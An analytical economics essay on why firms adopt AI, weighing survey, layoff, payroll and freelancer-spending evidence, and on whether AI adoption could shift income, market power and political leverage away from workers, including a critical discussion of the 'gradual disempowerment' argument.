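If employer power leads to automation and automation adds to employer power, the two could reinforce each other. Nobody has yet shown that firms with a low η buy more machines that replace workers, and theories differ on whether to expect this. There is more evidence that technology increases employer power, from studies of German factories and American offices, but both studies measure exposure to a technology rather than its use by particular firms.

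Even if both links exist, the loop may be weak. In the model from *Monopsony and Automation*, firms compare the cost of a machine with w(1 + 1/η). The fall in η from 10.3 to 5.9 in the most exposed jobs raises the factor 1 + 1/η by 6.6%. After allowing for lower wages and employment, the earlier formula gives an increase of about 3.7% in the value of labour relative to machinery. That would encourage automation about as much as a 4% fall in the cost of machines. To keep the loop going, the extra automation would have to lower η again by a similar amount, which seems unlikely after such a small change.

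In Balmaceda's model, the same fall in η would slow automation. Suppose a worker in the most exposed fifth adds $30 an hour to her firm's revenue. The wage rule puts her pay at about $27.40 an hour before the fall and $25.60 after it. A firm that could replace her with a machine costing $26 an hour would have done so before the fall, but would now keep her. Automation that increased employers' power would then lower the remaining workers' wages and give firms less reason to replace them.

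Bargaining could also create a feedback loop. If the threat of automation weakens a union, owners can expect to keep more of the return on their next machine, so hold-up theory predicts that they will invest more. The new machines then make the threat more believable in the next round of negotiations. Rubens's evidence from coal mines offers some support for the link from bargaining power to investment, and Byambasuren's evidence from factories offers some for the link from robots to bargaining power, but the two settings are a century apart and in different countries. The loop would also matter less for AI that firms rent by the month, since renting weakens the hold-up problem.

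## What surveys, layoff notices and payrolls show about why firms adopt AI

Most firms that use AI say they want to work more efficiently or make better decisions and products, and fewer say they want to cut labour costs. Large firms care more about labour costs than small firms do and are more likely to expect job cuts. The clearest losses of work so far are among freelancers and young workers, because firms can do without them simply by not hiring them.

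### What each motive predicts

Suppose AI lets a firm's 100 employees do work that used to take 110. The firm needs only about 91 of them if it can't sell more than before, but all 100 if it can sell 10% more. Output per worker rises by 10% either way, so we can't infer from a productivity gain why the firm adopted AI. The split of that gain between extra output and a smaller workforce is more useful evidence.

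| | Firms adopt AI to cut labour costs | Firms adopt AI to produce more or better |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Changes little | Rises |
| Employment | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Pay in the affected jobs | Falls or grows more slowly | Stays the same or rises |
| Prices | Fall if firms compete hard for customers | Fall for the same product, but may rise for a better one |

A firm's results can still differ from its intentions. A firm that adopts AI to cut costs may lower its prices and sell so much more that it has to hire, and one that adopts it to grow may lay people off if it finds too few buyers.

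### What executives expect

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers of American firms, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Executives whose firms had invested in AI rated possible reasons from 0 (not a motivation) to 4 (extremely important). Production efficiency had the highest average, at 2.9, followed by labour productivity and better decision-making, both at 2.7. Reducing labour costs averaged 2.0, or moderately important. It averaged 2.3 at firms with at least 500 employees and 1.9 at smaller ones, a wider gap than for any other reason.

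Baslandze and colleagues conclude that firms currently invest in AI to improve productivity, not to reduce their workforce or costs. The ratings don't quite support this, because an executive planning to cut staff could give high scores to both efficiency and labour productivity as reasons. A firm that goes from 100 employees to 91 while selling the same amount has improved both.

The executives' forecasts for their own firms are more informative. Half said AI would not replace any roles, 44% described roles it would replace, and the rest were unsure. Executives at large firms expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% in 2026, while those at small firms expected a slight increase. Weighted to represent the whole economy, the answers imply a loss of about 502,000 jobs, or 0.4%, with a margin of error from 78,000 to 925,000. They also imply that AI will raise revenue per worker by about 1.9%,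 with roughly four fifths of the gain coming from higher revenue and one fifth from employing fewer people.

*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports a split less favourable to workers. Its survey covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, so nearly half of the productivity gain would come from having fewer workers. Employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. This survey and the previous one cover different countries and periods, and revenue can rise because prices do, so the difference in the split may not mean much.

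### Surveys that ask about actual job cuts

The most direct evidence connecting firms' motives for using AI with jobs comes from a European Central Bank (ECB) survey on access to finance, which included questions about AI in the last quarter of 2025. Only 15% of euro area firms that used AI gave reducing labour costs as a reason, but these firms hired less and laid off more people. Firms that used AI for research and development tended to hire more. *Adopting and investing in AI* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI questions. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, more than 5,000 firms took part in the survey, and 70% used AI but only 7% used it intensively.

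The Brussels Times' *AI not replacing EU workers on a massive scale yet, says ECB* reports that, overall, firms that used AI frequently were 4% more likely to hire than occasional users. These are correlations. A firm with falling sales might look for ways to cut labour costs and also lay people off, whether or not AI could do any of their work. Growing firms may also have more money to spend on AI.

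In the United States, early adopters' stated reasons for using AI also did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries. TechInformed reports this finding from a July 2026 working paper by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates American GDP.

In the largest survey, the US Census Bureau asks firms how AI has affected their tasks and staff. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 responses from the winter of 2025–26. About 18% of firms used AI. Two thirds of these used it only to help people with their tasks, and 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. Around one in ten of the businesses contacted replied, so the results could be skewed if firms that use AI were more or less likely to answer.

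Bonney and colleagues also found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they had built AI into more of their business functions, such as marketing or IT, and had invested more in it. Use by individual workers made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for these two factors. An accountant who drafts emails with a chatbot still has the rest of her job to do, but a firm that reorganises its invoicing around software may need fewer accountants. Most firms that used AI had built it into three functions or fewer, so the low rate of job cuts partly reflects how little they had reorganised.

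*The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that in an earlier Census survey about 27% of firms using AI had replaced some tasks, but only about 5% had seen any change in employment. Comparisons over time are difficult because in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its main question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

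The newest figures come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's August 2026 survey of firms in its region. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers had used AI in the previous six months. The table shows how service firms that used AI had adjusted their workforces.

| Response to AI over six months | 2025 | 2026 |
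|---|---|---|
| Laid workers off | 1% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers than they otherwise would have | 12% | 15% |
| Hired more workers | About 13% | 13% |
| Retrained workers | 35% | Just over a third |

Layoffs have become more common, but far more firms changed their hiring than laid people off. Almost as many firms hired more people as hired fewer. The survey counts firms, not jobs, so one bank that stopped hiring graduates could outweigh several small firms that each added a technician.

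Firms have also overestimated how soon they would lay people off. In the 2025 survey, 13% of service firms using AI expected AI-related layoffs in the coming months (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, only 4% reported layoffs, though that question covered a different six months, so the comparison is not an exact test of the forecast.

### Layoffs that firms attribute to AI

Announcements of job cuts suggest a much larger role for AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. AI had become the leading reason by May 2026, according to the company's *Challenger Report* (2026). The table uses later counts from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

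| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

AI was no longer the leading reason by the autumn. Employers blamed market and economic conditions more often in September, October and November.

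The jump from October to November shows how much these totals depend on a few large announcements. In November, Procter & Gamble, an Ohio maker of household goods, said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030 and named AI as one of the reasons. Employers in Ohio announced 15,790 cuts that month, compared with 1,380 a year earlier, so this one plan may account for much of the AI total. Most of the jobs it plans to cut presumably still exist, and nobody outside the company can tell how many it would have cut without AI.

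Firms have a reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Layoffs caused by weak sales or overhiring make managers look bad, but attributing them to a new technology can make the company look modern. Some firms may instead avoid mentioning AI because they fear a public backlash, which would make the count too low. Challenger does not check the reasons firms give against how they use AI.

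The evidence that firms exaggerate AI's role is mostly indirect. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data company Lightcast, sees no sign in the data that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. The article suggests checking whether a firm can name the work that AI has changed. If it can't, its layoff plan looks like ordinary cost cutting. Total announced cuts fell by 41% while those attributed to AI more than doubled. A large new wave of AI layoffs would normally raise the total, though other layoffs may have happened to fall in the same year.

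Even if AI caused every job cut attributed to it in 2026, the total would be only about 0.1% of American jobs. That is compatible with the executives' forecast of a 0.4% fall, since firms can also shrink by not replacing people who leave, which layoff counts don't include.

### Firms that replaced freelancers

Spending records show what firms did, whatever reasons they gave. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works, to follow thousands of American businesses from 2021 to 2025. It compares their payments to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr with their payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. More than half of the businesses that paid for freelancers through these sites in the spring of 2022 were no longer doing so three years later.

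Stevens estimates how much AI it takes to replace a freelancer by comparing firms that relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that relied on them little. By the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending that went to freelance sites had fallen 15 percentage points more at the firms that had relied on freelancers most than at those that had relied on them least, and the share that went to AI had risen 0.8 points more. He estimates that the most reliant firms spent 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelancers. His estimate for a group that had relied on freelancers somewhat less is 30 cents, and he thinks the truth is probably in between.

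The 3-cent estimate is probably too low. The 15-point and 0.8-point changes imply about 5 cents, and the 20- to 25-fold saving that Stevens also reports implies 4 or 5. A bigger problem is that he chose the heaviest users by their spending in a single quarter. A start-up that paid a freelancer to build its website that spring would have spent less later even without AI. The heaviest users' spending had been significantly higher at the end of 2021, so it was already changing before ChatGPT. If half of the 15-point fall would have happened anyway, the cost would be about 11 cents per dollar.

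Stevens also leaves out some costs of using AI. He can't observe what firms paid Google or Microsoft for AI, or how much time their own employees spent using it to do work that freelancers used to do. If an employee paid $40 an hour spends an hour producing an article that a freelancer would have written for $100, the firm saves at most $60, even if the software is free.

Even so, replacing freelancers can't be the main reason these businesses buy AI. Freelance sites' share of all the spending in the data fell by about half a percentage point, from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic's share rose from zero to 2.85%. Most of the AI spending must therefore have replaced something else or paid for work that firms had not bought before. These businesses are Ramp customers that already used freelance sites, so they may be keener on new technology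 than most firms.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

Stevens cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used payroll records to measure the fall in young people's employment mentioned earlier. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, even after allowing for shocks that affected a whole firm, and that pay changed little.

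This comparison rules out the explanation that young people exposed to AI simply worked at firms that were doing badly. But the researchers measured exposure to AI, not its use. Firms may also have hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic, or moved their work abroad, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) comes closer to observing use. The May 2026 version follows about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms through online CVs. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, which was under 4% of the firms, but they had about 16% of the jobs.

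Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed similar trends until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment continued to grow as before. Comparing junior and senior staff within the same firm gives a similar result and removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally. Junior employment fell because adopters hired fewer juniors, not because they laid more off. Fewer juniors left than at other firms, but the drop in hiring was much larger.

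In experiments, AI tools usually help inexperienced workers the most, but Hosseini and Lichtinger explain how these tools can still lead firms to hire fewer such workers. Suppose a law firm needs 100 contracts checked each week and a junior can check 10, so it employs ten juniors. If AI checks 30 contracts on its own and helps each junior check 14, the firm needs only five. It would need more juniors if AI also let them take over some of the senior lawyers' work. But job advertisements at firms that adopted AI show little sign of this, and tasks that AI can do have become less common in advertisements for junior jobs.

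The main objection is that adopters differ from other firms in ways that might explain the fall. They are larger, and many may have hired heavily during the pandemic. The researchers control for changes in each industry and find no evidence that junior jobs at adopters are more sensitive to interest rates. They also track junior employment before and after each firm first advertised for AI specialists. It was stable in the two years before that date and about 8% lower two years after it. This makes a general downturn a less likely cause, but a firm that decides to reorganise might both stop hiring juniors and advertise for AI specialists.

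The fall also began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is early for a new technology to have taken over much work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, some of the lost jobs could come back.

The effect on young workers as a whole is probably much smaller than 9%. If adopters employ 16% of juniors, a 9% fall at those firms removes about 1.4% of all junior jobs, and other firms may have hired some of the people whom adopters did not. However, some firms counted as non-adopters may have used AI without advertising for specialists, in which case the true effect at adopters is larger.

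Growth elsewhere in a firm can also make up for the work that AI takes over. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) covers American firms from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. Demand fell for occupations whose tasks AI could do, but it fell less when AI affected only a few of those tasks, because workers could spend more time on the others. Adopting firms also became more productive and hired more people, so total employment changed little.

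These studies measure jobs but don't measure why firms adopt AI. Junior employment would fall both at a firm that replaces its junior copywriters to save money and at one that spends their salaries on product design instead. But we would expect the second firm to hire more people elsewhere in the business, as Hampole and colleagues found.

### Small productivity gains so far

Executives think AI has raised productivity by more than their own figures imply. Those surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues estimated that AI raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their estimates of its effects on revenue and employment imply a gain of only 0.6%. For 2026 they expected a gain of 3.0%, while their revenue and employment estimates implied 1.8%. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue takes time to catch up with better work. Executives may also overestimate the gain, especially as few firms measure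 it.

The smaller figure could still be too high for the economy as a whole. Revenue per worker grew most at firms that wanted to develop better products or reach customers more effectively. In 2025, the gain was about 0.8 percentage points larger at firms that considered either reason very important. If one hotel uses AI to win guests from another, its revenue rises but the country's output doesn't. Higher prices would also raise revenue without increasing output.

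Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy vary widely. Baslandze and colleagues cite Acemoglu's prediction that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The average firm's survey answers implied a gain of 0.5% in 2025 alone and an expected gain of 1.5% in 2026. Either Acemoglu's estimate is too low, or much of what these firms report is revenue taken from rivals, higher prices or optimism. American productivity has grown faster since 2024, but Baslandze and colleagues say AI's contribution is unclear.

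Current AI adoption does not look much like so-so automation, which displaces many workers for a small saving. Firms have displaced few workers so far, and the saving on freelancers appears large even if AI costs several times what Stevens estimates. The total gain is small mainly because firms still use AI for little of their work. At the median service firm that used AI in the New York survey, only 17% of workers used it, and executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

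The earlier formula, which multiplies the share of costs affected by the saving on each task, leads to the same conclusion. If AI did everything the businesses in Stevens's data once bought from freelance sites, at 30% of the price, they would save 70% of 0.66%, or less than half a percent of their spending. A so-so technology would have to displace far more work to save the same amount.

Firms that adopt AI mainly to cut labour costs may be an exception. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, these firms did not have a clearly larger gain in revenue per worker than other adopters. Revenue per worker should rise even with so-so automation, because it reflects the reduction in workers but not the cost of the software that replaced them. The lack of a clearly larger gain therefore suggests that these firms had not yet replaced many people, but it doesn't show how much they would save if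 they did.

### No data on motives and employer power

None of these surveys or records compares the motives of employers that have more power over wages with the motives of those that have less. Large firms' greater interest in labour costs fits Azar and colleagues' model if these firms also have more power over wages. But that interest could also arise because large firms have more people doing the same routine task and can spread the cost of adapting AI over more work. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of large firms' jobs and the size of their wage bills, and don't mention employer power.

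An executive who chooses "reducing labour costs" in a survey might mean that AI is cheaper than the workers it replaces, or that hiring fewer people lets the firm offer lower pay. To distinguish between these reasons, researchers could ask whether AI had let the firm fill its remaining jobs without raising wages.

The freelance data are unlikely to capture this second motive at all, because a firm agrees a price with each freelancer separately. Evidently, firms can have a strong reason to replace workers even when this does not hold down anyone else's pay.

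Employer power may also matter little for AI adoption at present, because price does not hold most firms back. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 42% of firms that had not invested in AI thought the technology was too immature, while only 18% thought it was too expensive. In the New York survey, about half of non-users said AI did not suit their kind of work, and cost was among the least common reasons for not using it. If the automation threshold limits these firms, Azar and colleagues' model predicts that more power over wages would not make them automate more. As AI becomes able to do more of their work, its price relative to labour should matter more, and so should employer power.

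The Census Bureau could test this by linking firms' answers about AI to the kind of worker records described earlier. If Azar and colleagues are right, firms with a low η should automate more tasks than other firms of the same size and industry, but only where AI can do tasks that firms don't yet use it for.

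## Whether cost-driven AI adoption concentrates economic and political power

Firms that adopt AI mainly to cut labour costs have eliminated few jobs so far, but some researchers worry that power would end up with fewer people if many more firms did this. Income could move from workers to owners, large firms could grow at the expense of small ones, or AI suppliers could gain power over everyone who depends on them. Workers could also lose political influence because governments and firms would no longer need their labour. Any of these could happen without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

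### Income moving from workers to owners

The labour share in the United States fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). If AI takes over more tasks, more income will probably go to the owners of firms and machines. Since a small part of the population owns most of this capital, inequality would rise.

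A smaller labour share does not always mean lower wages, because the average hourly wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. In the table, output per hour starts at $60.

| | Output per hour | Labour share | Wage | Owners' income per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $60 | 60% | $36.00 | $24.00 |
| So-so automation | $61 | 55% | $33.55 | $27.45 |
| Highly productive automation | $75 | 55% | $41.25 | $33.75 |
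| More employer power, no automation | $60 | 53% | $32.00 | $28.00 |

In the last row, η falls from 3 to 2, so under the wage rule pay drops from 75% to 67% of marginal revenue product, and the labour share falls in proportion.

Workers lose from so-so automation and gain from highly productive automation, although the labour share falls equally in both cases. Owners gain $3.45 an hour in the first case and $9.75 in the second, so they can gain more from AI that raises wages than from AI that lowers wages.

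Autor and Kausik prove a general version of this result. They assume a competitive economy in which doubling both labour and capital doubles output. The labour share that gives the highest wage then depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. If the actual share is above that level, automation that reduces it raises wages. They estimate that it is above that level in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries. They find that a 1% fall in the US labour share, such as from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

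These estimates are much weaker than the proof, because they depend on the units in which capital is measured. In a simplified version of Autor and Kausik's equation,

output per hour = productivity × (capital per hour)^(1 − labour share)

Suppose firms use $200 of capital per hour of work. If the labour share falls from 60% to 59% and productivity stays the same, output rises by 5.4%, which more than makes up for workers' smaller share. But if we measure capital in thousands of dollars, the same $200 becomes 0.2 and output falls by 1.6%, even though only the units have changed. With capital in dollars and a labour share of 60%, the simplified equation implies that a lower share raises wages in any country with more than about $5 of capital per hour of work, which includes every rich country. The twelve-country result is therefore poor evidence that more automation would raise wages, though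 wages can rise while the labour share falls.

Autor and Kausik also accept that their result would not apply if employers' market power were reducing the labour share. In that case, they expect wages to fall directly, as in the last row of the table.

If employers set wages but η stays the same, workers receive a constant fraction of their marginal revenue product. Wages are lower at every level of automation, but the same level still gives the highest wage. If η falls as AI spreads, workers may lose what they would have gained. In the example of highly productive automation, η would have to fall from 3 to about 1.9 to bring the wage back to $36. That would reduce pay relative to marginal revenue product by about 13%, roughly twice the effect implied by the estimated falls in η after ChatGPT's release.

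Employers with power over wages may also choose different machines than competitive firms would. In the earlier local-market example, a single employer bought four $24 machines that competitive firms would have rejected. Its revenue rose from $444 to $512 an hour, but the wage fell from $13.33 to $12 and labour's share of revenue fell from 40% to 28%. Output can therefore rise without raising wages when an employer automates partly to hold wages down.

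### Large firms gaining on small ones

Because automation has fixed costs, large firms tend to automate first. In *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Firooz, Liu and Wang studied 12 groups of American industries, mostly in manufacturing, from 2007 to 2018. A tenfold rise in robots per worker was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in the top 1% of firms' share of sales, which averaged 31%. The estimate rises to about 9 points when the researchers use the spread of robots in Europe, as Azar and colleagues did.

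Robot use had no clear relationship with the largest firms' share of employment, presumably because those firms expanded by adding robots instead of workers. The researchers estimate that a 40% fall in robot prices can explain about half of the rise in sales concentration in American manufacturing since the early 2000s.

However, the data are limited to public companies and leave out car making, a major user of robots, because it has too few firms. In the estimates that use European data, the difference between the effects on sales and employment could be due to chance. Firooz and colleagues do not treat their results as proof that robots caused the rise in concentration.

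A firm can gain power over its customers without gaining power over its workers. If the largest firms sell more but don't employ a larger share of workers, they may leave workers with as many employers to choose from as before. National sales figures don't show how many firms hire in a particular town.

AI's effect on market concentration may change as it spreads. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) measure firms' use of AI by the share of their job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm's share of sales rose about 8 percentage points more in industries where this measure grew one standard deviation more. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was 0.1 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance.

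In one model of AI adoption, firms pay a fixed cost to start using AI. When few firms use it, cheaper AI mainly helps the large firms that already have it. As more firms become able to afford it, smaller firms start taking customers from the largest ones. Concentration therefore rises at first and then falls, with a peak when about 15% of firms use AI. The same pattern appears even if firms can improve their AI with their own data, which gives large firms an advantage. Since about 18% of American firms use AI, the model predicts that further adoption will reduce concentration.

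That forecast is less certain than it sounds, because the researchers set up their model to represent the current economy, and adoption in it is 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak. The paper is also an incomplete draft. It is safer to conclude that AI need not keep increasing concentration than that the US has already passed the peak.

Even if concentration falls, large firms may be able to charge high prices. Industries with faster growth in AI job advertisements also had faster growth in prices relative to costs, both before and after 2019. In the model of Firooz and colleagues, cheaper AI raises prices relative to costs because firms that use it pass only part of the saving on to customers. Firooz and colleagues do not study whether these firms also gain power over wages.

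The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also reports mixed evidence in *Competition in the age of AI* (2026). Older, non-generative AI was not associated with significant increases in firms' market power. Exposure to generative AI suggested opportunities for smaller firms, but also advantages for firms that already had strong capabilities. Prices relative to costs grew faster at firms that patented AI technology, especially in information and communications. Large companies often bought AI start-ups, which might otherwise have become their competitors.

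According to an earlier OECD (2025) paper, AI could help small firms by doing work they would otherwise have to hire people for, and by reducing the size a firm needs to be to compete. For example, a two-person shop that can't afford an accountant might use AI for its bookkeeping. This would in a sense cut a labour cost, but it would also help the shop compete with large firms.

So-so automation may favour large firms more than highly productive automation does. In the earlier example, a firm had to produce 50,000 units to recover the $50,000 cost of an installation that saved $1 per unit. If the installation saved $5 per unit, the firm would need to produce only 10,000, so more small firms could afford it. But the first firms to install the better system could also undercut the rest by more. Better AI could therefore increase concentration at first and reduce it later.

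### AI suppliers gaining on everyone else

A firm that replaces workers with AI comes to depend on the company that supplies the AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines what happens if that supplier can set the price. It describes a "double harm", in which displaced workers lose when AI is cheap and lose again when its price rises.

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour, and a supplier offers AI that can do her work for $12. Firms replace workers like her, and she finds another job at $15 because many displaced workers are looking for the same kind of work. The supplier then raises its price to $14. The firms don't rehire her, because AI still costs less than the $15 they would have to pay her, but they charge their customers more. She still earns $15 and now pays more for what she buys.

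In the main model of Athey and Scott Morton, a small rise in the price of AI doesn't lead firms to use fewer machines and more people, as it normally would, because each firm makes an all-or-nothing choice between AI and the workers it replaces. The supplier can raise its price until firms would almost do better to go back to workers. This limit falls with displaced workers' wages, from $20 to $15 in the example.

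The supplier can charge for access as well as for use. Usage fees raise the cost of each product, while access fees discourage new firms from starting, so customers have fewer products to choose from. Athey and Scott Morton find that displaced workers typically lose from both fees, but higher fees can reduce the loss or even help these workers if other industries need different kinds of workers in nearly fixed proportions.

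The paper's result also assumes that the country imports its AI, so the supplier's profits leave the economy. This assumption fits many countries better than the United States, where several leading suppliers are based. The paper suggests that it may also be a reasonable approximation where domestic profits go to only a few people. But if American suppliers' profits are spent or taxed in the US, some of the money returns to the economy, even if little of it reaches displaced workers.

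*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI competes directly with some workers, while others, such as engineers, build it. In this model, a monopoly supplier produces less AI than competing suppliers would and charges more for it, so firms adopt it more slowly and the wages of replaceable workers fall less.

The table shows a simple case with one replaceable worker and one engineer, who each earned $20 an hour before AI. It uses the parameters from the researchers' simulations and assumes AI is four times as productive as it had to be for firms to start using it.

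| Dollars an hour | Before AI | Competing suppliers | Monopoly supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable worker's pay | 20.00 | 10.00 | 13.90 |
| Engineer's pay | 20.00 | 40.00 | 28.80 |
| Supplier's profit | 0 | 0 | 4.70 |
| Total output | 40.00 | 50.00 | 47.40 |

The replaceable worker is better off with the monopoly, before any taxes or transfers, although the economy produces less. The engineer is worse off because the monopoly needs less of her labour. As in the standard monopsony model, the monopoly also limits its hiring of engineers because hiring more would raise their wages.

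The two papers disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how firms use AI. In Jackson and Kanik's model, firms use AI and workers side by side, so they shift back to workers when AI becomes more expensive. In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, firms have to choose one or the other. A monopoly AI supplier that raises prices might therefore slow job losses in a call centre where AI answers some of the calls, but not bring back jobs in one where AI has already replaced all the workers.

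Recent prices don't yet show the second half of the double harm. A 2026 OECD policy brief estimates that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers grew from 9 to 47 over the same period. Over about three years, the number offering the best performance for the price rose from two to eight, and few stayed in that group for more than several months. A business may still spend more on AI than before, because AI agents use far more computing per task than a simple chatbot.

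Other parts of the industry are much more concentrated. In 2023, Nvidia made about 90% of graphics processors, the chips used to train and run most AI, and three companies provided 74% of cloud computing. Some of the largest technology companies sell both computing power and AI models, so they could favour their own products. A company that controls something all model developers need can raise its price even when those developers compete with each other.

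Suppliers can charge more above their costs when their AI is more productive. Suppose firms would have to pay a worker $20 an hour to do a job. A supplier whose AI costs $18 an hour to provide can earn at most $2 an hour before firms go back to workers, while a supplier whose AI costs $6 can earn up to $14. If displaced workers' wages fall to $15, the first supplier loses its customers, but the second can still earn up to $9. Suppliers would therefore probably gain more power from highly productive AI than from so-so automation, even though highly productive AI would give society more to share.

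A monopoly supplier's early profits may also poorly predict its later power. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, the supplier's profit is smaller than the replaceable workers' total loss until AI is about six times as productive as when firms first adopted it.

### Workers losing political leverage

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology does not automatically benefit most people. It has done so when it raised demand for workers and when workers were strong enough to claim a share of the gains. If AI makes workers less necessary, they may earn less and find it harder to demand a share of what AI produces.

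Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument about AI that can do almost all human work. They think people could lose control of society without any AI system deliberately seizing power. The political part of their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Governments and businesses serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and military service.
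2. AI will do most of this work better or more cheaply, and competition will push firms and governments to use it.
3. Once governments and businesses no longer depend on people, voting, laws and consumer choice will not be enough to keep them serving people's interests.
4. Those who gain economic power from AI will use it to gain political power, which will bring them still more economic power.
5. People will not manage to stop this in time.

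The best evidence that AI adoption could concentrate power concerns governments' dependence on people. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. They also point to rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other resources, so they depend less on taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) extends the comparison with rentier states to an economy in which owners of capital can produce wealth by renting AI workers.

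In its comparison with oil states, *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and says that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which are fairly wealthy and provide many public services. Their citizens have little say in how they are governed, however, which shows that people can have a comfortable income without much political power. Norway, which Autor and Kausik mention as a counterexample, invests its oil profits in a public fund and remains a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found oil, and most adults there still work and pay taxes. We don't know whether its institutions would survive if the economy no longer needed most people's labour.

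The replacement of workers by AI is mostly a prediction. Kulveit and colleagues say that the American labour share has stayed near 60% for over a century, while Autor and Kausik cite official figures in which it has fallen by more than nine percentage points since 1987. Either way, the economy still depends heavily on workers, and only 2% of American firms told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their employment. But AI is improving quickly, so current employment may be a poor guide to how much work people will do later.

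Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why AI's replacement of workers could speed up. Firms can copy AI systems and run them all day, without paying the minimum wage or payroll taxes. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make AI look even better by comparison. The fall in junior hiring soon after ChatGPT's release might be an early example, if firms were acting on what they expected AI to do. But in Balmaceda's model, the threat of automation can encourage workers to train.

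The threat of automation can weaken workers' bargaining position before they lose their jobs. It could also make strikes less effective. An employer that could start using AI quickly would lose less during a strike, even if AI were too expensive to replace workers permanently.

The failure of elections and laws is much more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments need soldiers and police willing to follow orders. If AI could monitor the population and put down protests by itself, a government would have less reason to fear that its forces might refuse. This would remove a limit on dictators in particular, but no government has yet managed without human soldiers and police.

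In a democracy, people don't need to work to have political influence. Retired people vote, and governments spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare. This is a reason to doubt that workers would lose all their influence along with their jobs. But we can't infer from this what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed, because retired people live in societies that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire one day.

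AI profits could plausibly be turned into political power, but the likely size of this effect is unknown. The OECD brief warns that large AI companies could lobby to shape regulation in their own favour. Athey and Scott Morton note that concentrated ownership, even by domestic firms, could make it harder to tax AI's owners. Neither measures how much influence AI profits have bought. There is even less evidence for the more specific claim that economic and political power would keep increasing each other.

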